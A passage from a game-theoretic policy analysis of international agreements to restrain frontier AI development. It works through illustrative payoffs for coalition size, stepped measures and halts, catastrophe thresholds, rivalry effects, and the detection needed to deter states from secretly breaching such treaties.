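| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation fails after month 18.9, when monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, a joint pause becomes safer and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible until month 31.8, when the game stops applying because a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

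The monitoring costs are the closest thing in these works to a marginal cost curve for AI restraint, and they are convex. They rise by 0.15 over the first six months and by 0.34 between months 18 and 24. A different price for monitoring would scale all the costs without changing the curve's shape. However, the curve covers only the cost of deterring cheating. The game doesn't allow partial restraint or include a cost for postponing the benefits of AI.

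Gan calls the inputs a scenario, not estimates, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Several other inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose own plan calls for a five-year pause.

The dates depend heavily on the inputs. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation fails after month 10.9. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original price of monitoring.

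The game's risks are also lower than those in Gan's own hazard model, where the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent with a joint 36-month pause. With those figures, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than resume development, so its threat to resume wouldn't deter the follower.

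## Coalition sizes for AI restraint under each shape

Gan's game has two players, so it can show whether an agreement holds but not how many states would join one. A non-exhaustive search of preprint archives and the web in December 2026 found no paper that computes stable coalition sizes for AI agreements. The closest work deals with pairs of states or development teams.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states choosing between pausing and racing to superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. A state then does best to pause if its rival pauses, once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad, the state does best to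 pause even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues leave larger numbers of states to future work, but expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *To regulate or not* (2019) allows any number of development teams, but the teams choose between safe and unsafe work in each round and have no treaty to join.

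The participation game can still be worked through for an invented case with five states capable of building frontier AI. All the payoffs below are illustrative, not estimates. The states are assumed to be identical, which limits the example, because *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the treaty model to space debris, reports that differences among states can allow larger coalitions.

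### A gradual slowdown

Suppose one unit of restraint is a six-month delay in building more capable systems. As in the three-state example, the benefit is Q and the cost is q²/2.

| | No agreement | Coalition of three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay by each member | – | 18 months | 30 months |
| Delay by each outsider | 6 months | 6 months | – |
| Member's payoff | – | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Outsider's payoff | 4.5 | 10.5 | – |
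| Total payoff | 22.5 | 40.5 | 62.5 |

A fourth state would get 9 by joining and 10.5 by staying out, so the coalition stops at three. It achieves 45 percent of the possible gains from cooperation (18 of 40).

Assuming linear marginal cost is probably too optimistic. The difficulty of finding small chip clusters and the growing value of lost growth both suggest that marginal cost is convex. If the cost is q³/3, only two states join. Each delays by about eight and a half months instead of six, and together they achieve 21 percent of the possible gains.

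### Cheap measures, then a halt

Now suppose restraint comes in two steps. Safety tests, reporting and advance notice of large training runs provide 0.4 units of restraint at a cost of 0.5. A halt to frontier training provides one full unit at a cost of 3.2. Neither is worthwhile for a state acting alone.

| States in the coalition | What members do | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
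| 2 | Cheap measures | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Cheap measures | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Cheap measures | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | Halt | 1.8 | – |

Two agreements are stable. In one, two states take the low-cost measures and a third state stays out, because it gets 0.8 by staying out and would get 0.7 by joining. The total gain is 3 out of a possible 9.

In the other, all five states halt. If one left, halting would no longer be worthwhile for the remaining four, so they would go back to the cheap measures and the leaver would get 1.6 instead of 1.8.

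An agreement among all five states would be unstable if it left out the halt. With only the low-cost measures, each state would get 1.5, but a state that left would get 1.6. Adding the halt raises each state's payoff by only 0.3, but that is enough to keep the fifth state from leaving. A negotiator who dropped the halt to make the treaty easier to sign would therefore lose members.

### A threshold that may need everyone

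In the third case, restraint has value only if enough states halt to avert a catastrophe that would cost each state 10. A halt still costs 3.2.

If everyone knows that one unrestrained state is enough to cause the catastrophe, all five states halt, and each is 6.8 better off than if the catastrophe happened. A state that left would save 3.2 and lose 10, so the agreement meets the earlier condition for a known threshold.

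Suppose instead that states think there is a 50 percent chance that safety requires all five to halt, a 30 percent chance that four are enough and a 20 percent chance that three are enough. If four are already halting, the fifth state's halt removes a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. That reduction is worth 5 to the fifth state, more than 3.2, so it joins.

The agreement shrinks when the threshold is less certain. If the number of states needed is equally likely to be anything from one to five, each state that halts lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth 2 to the state, which is less than the cost of halting. The stable coalition then has two members, who get 0.8 each, while the three outsiders get 4 each. The risk of catastrophe is still 60 percent.

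The inverse link between coalition size and possible gain also returns in this version. If the catastrophe cost each state 3.5 instead of 10, all five would join, because a halt would be worthwhile only if they all took part. The possible gain would be 1.5 instead of 34.

### Rivals whose restraint lowers the cost

The fourth case again uses a benefit of 1 per halt, with no low-cost measures. A state that halts alone bears a cost of 3.2, partly because it falls behind its rivals. Each rival that also halts reduces this cost by an amount that represents the strength of the rivalry.

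| Reduction in cost for each rival that halts | Stable coalition | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 3 or 5 | 43% or 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100% |

This matches the pattern in Barrett's treaties with increasing returns. A mild rivalry effect makes the coalition smaller, and a strong one leads every state to join. At intermediate strengths, either outcome is stable.

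### Two, three and ten states

The next table changes the number of states and keeps the costs of the first two cases.

| Number of states | Gradual slowdown, straight marginal cost | Gradual slowdown, convex marginal cost | Cheap measures, then a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 members, 100% of gains | 2 members, 100% | 2 members, 100% |
| 3 | 3 members, 100% | 2 members, 53% | 2 members, 67% |
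| 5 | 3 members, 45% | 2 members, 21% | 2 members, 33%, or 5 members, 100% |
| 10 | 3 members, 12% | 2 members, 6% | 2 members, 10%, or 5 members, 50% |

With two states there is no paradox. When benefits are linear, the second state never loses by joining the first, whatever the cost curve. (In the last column, two or three states would not find a halt worthwhile even together, so full cooperation means only the cheap measures.)

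On the smooth curves, the formula sets the coalition at two or three states, and the share of the gains it achieves depends mostly on how many states there are in total. With linear marginal cost, going from three states to ten cuts that share from 100 to 12 percent. Switching to convex marginal cost at ten states only cuts it from 12 to 6 percent. The choice between a smooth curve and a stepped one matters more than the choice between smooth curves, since with ten states the stepped curve allows an agreement that achieves half the gains.

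The small-coalition paradox is a much weaker objection to an AI treaty than to a climate treaty, as long as few states can build frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by citing how concentrated computing power and talent are, but they add that more states might build the capacity later. An agreement that included both capable states could then include only some of ten.

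### Would the small agreement come first?

The stepped case has stable agreements of two states and of five, and the smaller one looks easier to reach. The United States and China could agree on reporting and testing, but a third state would then lose 0.1 by joining them, and the game has no mechanism for moving the states from that agreement to a halt.

One reply is that all five states would prefer the halt. The two members would go from 0.3 to 1.8 and the three outsiders from 0.8 to 1.8. If the treaty took effect only once all five had ratified it, no state would lose by joining early. The three outsiders would have to coordinate, but a climate treaty has to bring in far more governments.

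The other reply is that the obstacle is tiny. If membership gave each state a private benefit worth slightly more than 0.1, the third and fourth states would gain by joining, and the fifth would gain even without that benefit. The agreement could then grow one state at a time.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two benefits that could be reserved for members. Members could share AI resources and technology, or use trade as an incentive, with an international body certifying which states meet the standards. Trade looks like the safer incentive for states that already have frontier developers, because sharing technology with them could speed up the work that the treaty is meant to stop. Either benefit would be an addition to the participation game, in which outsiders get everything that members get.

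### Small changes in the cost of a halt

The agreement among all five states is stable only if a halt costs more than 2.9 and no more than 3.4. At a cost of 3.45, each member would get 1.55 by staying and 1.6 by leaving. At 2.85, four states would be enough to make a halt worthwhile, so one of the five would leave. One of the remaining four would then leave too, because it would get 1.15 by staying and 1.2 by leaving. In both cases, only the agreement between two states is stable.

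Nobody can estimate the cost of halting AI development to within 10%. The cost would also probably rise during the halt, so an agreement that is stable when states sign it could be unstable two years later.

This objection is right about the agreement of five but overstates the danger to large agreements in general. When a halt costs between 2.3 and 2.8, four states can form a stable agreement. Either four or five states can sustain a halt at 83 percent of the costs between 2.3 and 3.5, the same fraction as in the solar example. At the remaining costs in that range, a state gains at most 0.1 by leaving, so the private benefit that helps the agreement grow would also hold it together. Above 3.5, no such benefit is worth providing, because even five states acting together would prefer the cheap measures.

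### Disagreement about the danger

The threshold agreement assumes that all five states see the same risk. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates how high the risk of doom must be for a state to prefer not to build superintelligence if its rival isn't building it. A 10 percent risk is enough if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent risk is enough if doom is 99 times as bad. The essay concludes that above this level of risk, an agreement needs no enforcement in principle, and that the hard part is assuring each side that the other is complying.

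The essay's condition would be the same for five states or fifty, because a state that builds alone weighs only its own gamble. But each additional state might judge the gamble differently. If each state independently has a 90 percent chance of finding the risk too high, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent for two states, 59 percent for five and 35 percent for ten.

The more worried states could pay a less worried one to halt. In the example with a 50 percent chance that safety requires all five, suppose the fifth state puts that chance at only 20 percent. Halting is then worth 2 to it and costs 3.2, so it needs another 1.2. Each of the other four expects to lose 5 if the fifth stays out, and they could cover the shortfall by paying 0.3 each. But every state would then have a reason to claim to be less worried than it is.

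Scher and colleagues argue that military force must be available as a last resort because some governments may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. Their draft treaty provides for reviews of any such action to prevent abuse. A credible threat of force would deter a sceptical state whatever it believed about AI, but the agreement would then be stable because of the threat rather than the shape of costs or benefits.

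### A secret breach

So far, we have assumed that a state that stops restraining itself does so openly, and that the others respond. Barrett argued in his 1998 paper that a treaty which can deter withdrawal can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheater can do is what it would do after leaving. But he assumed that every state can see what the others do. A state that secretly trains a frontier model keeps the benefit of the others' restraint until they find out.

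The next table compares the two kinds of breach. The last column gives the chance of detection that would make cheating unprofitable, if detection comes early enough for the others to respond as they would to an open withdrawal.

| Agreement | Honest member's payoff | After leaving openly | After cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual slowdown, three members | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 100% |
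| Cheap measures, two members | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Cheap measures available, five members halt | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 92% |
| Threshold known to need all five | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Threshold with a 50% chance of needing all five | 6.8 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Strong rivalry (0.8), five members | 5 | 4 | 4 | None |

The stepped agreement is hard to police. A member has little to lose by leaving openly but a lot to gain by cheating, because the other four would maintain a halt. If those four threatened to drop all restraint when they caught a cheater, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall to 55 percent. But the threat isn't credible, since they would get 1.1 each by keeping the less demanding measures and nothing by dropping them. The agreement between two states is much easier to police, which is one more reason to expect the small agreement to form first.

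The last three agreements need no inspectors, because a cheater would do worse than an honest member even if nobody noticed. This is the best reply to the objection, but it leaves out the lead that a secret programme would gain over paused rivals. Undetected cheating would be worthwhile if that lead were worth more than 1 in the rivalry case, or more than 1.8 in the threshold case with a 50 percent chance.

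Gan counts the value of a lead and still finds that a fairly low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. In the two-state example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time makes cheating no better than complying, because detection brings back an all-out race. But in the stepped agreement, the cheater can still expect four states to take the low-cost measures.

Monitoring that deters a state from cheating also doesn't guarantee safety if the state cheats anyway. At Gan's 32 percent, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted to lower that figure would have to pay for more monitoring than deterrence requires.

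Closely matched states would find this harder. If two rivals are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. With Gan's baseline costs, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive. If the lead must be twelve months, cooperation can last until month 12.4 of the pause, compared with month 18.9 in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible in some cases where it otherwise couldn't start.

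Aarne and Petrie compare kinds of agreement by how much defecting first would improve a state's chance of winning the race. They note that an agreement based only on verification may look less stable on this measure, since members could more easily defect without warning. For the stepped agreement, inspections that nearly always detect cheating would still not be enough if they detected it too late for the other four to catch up.
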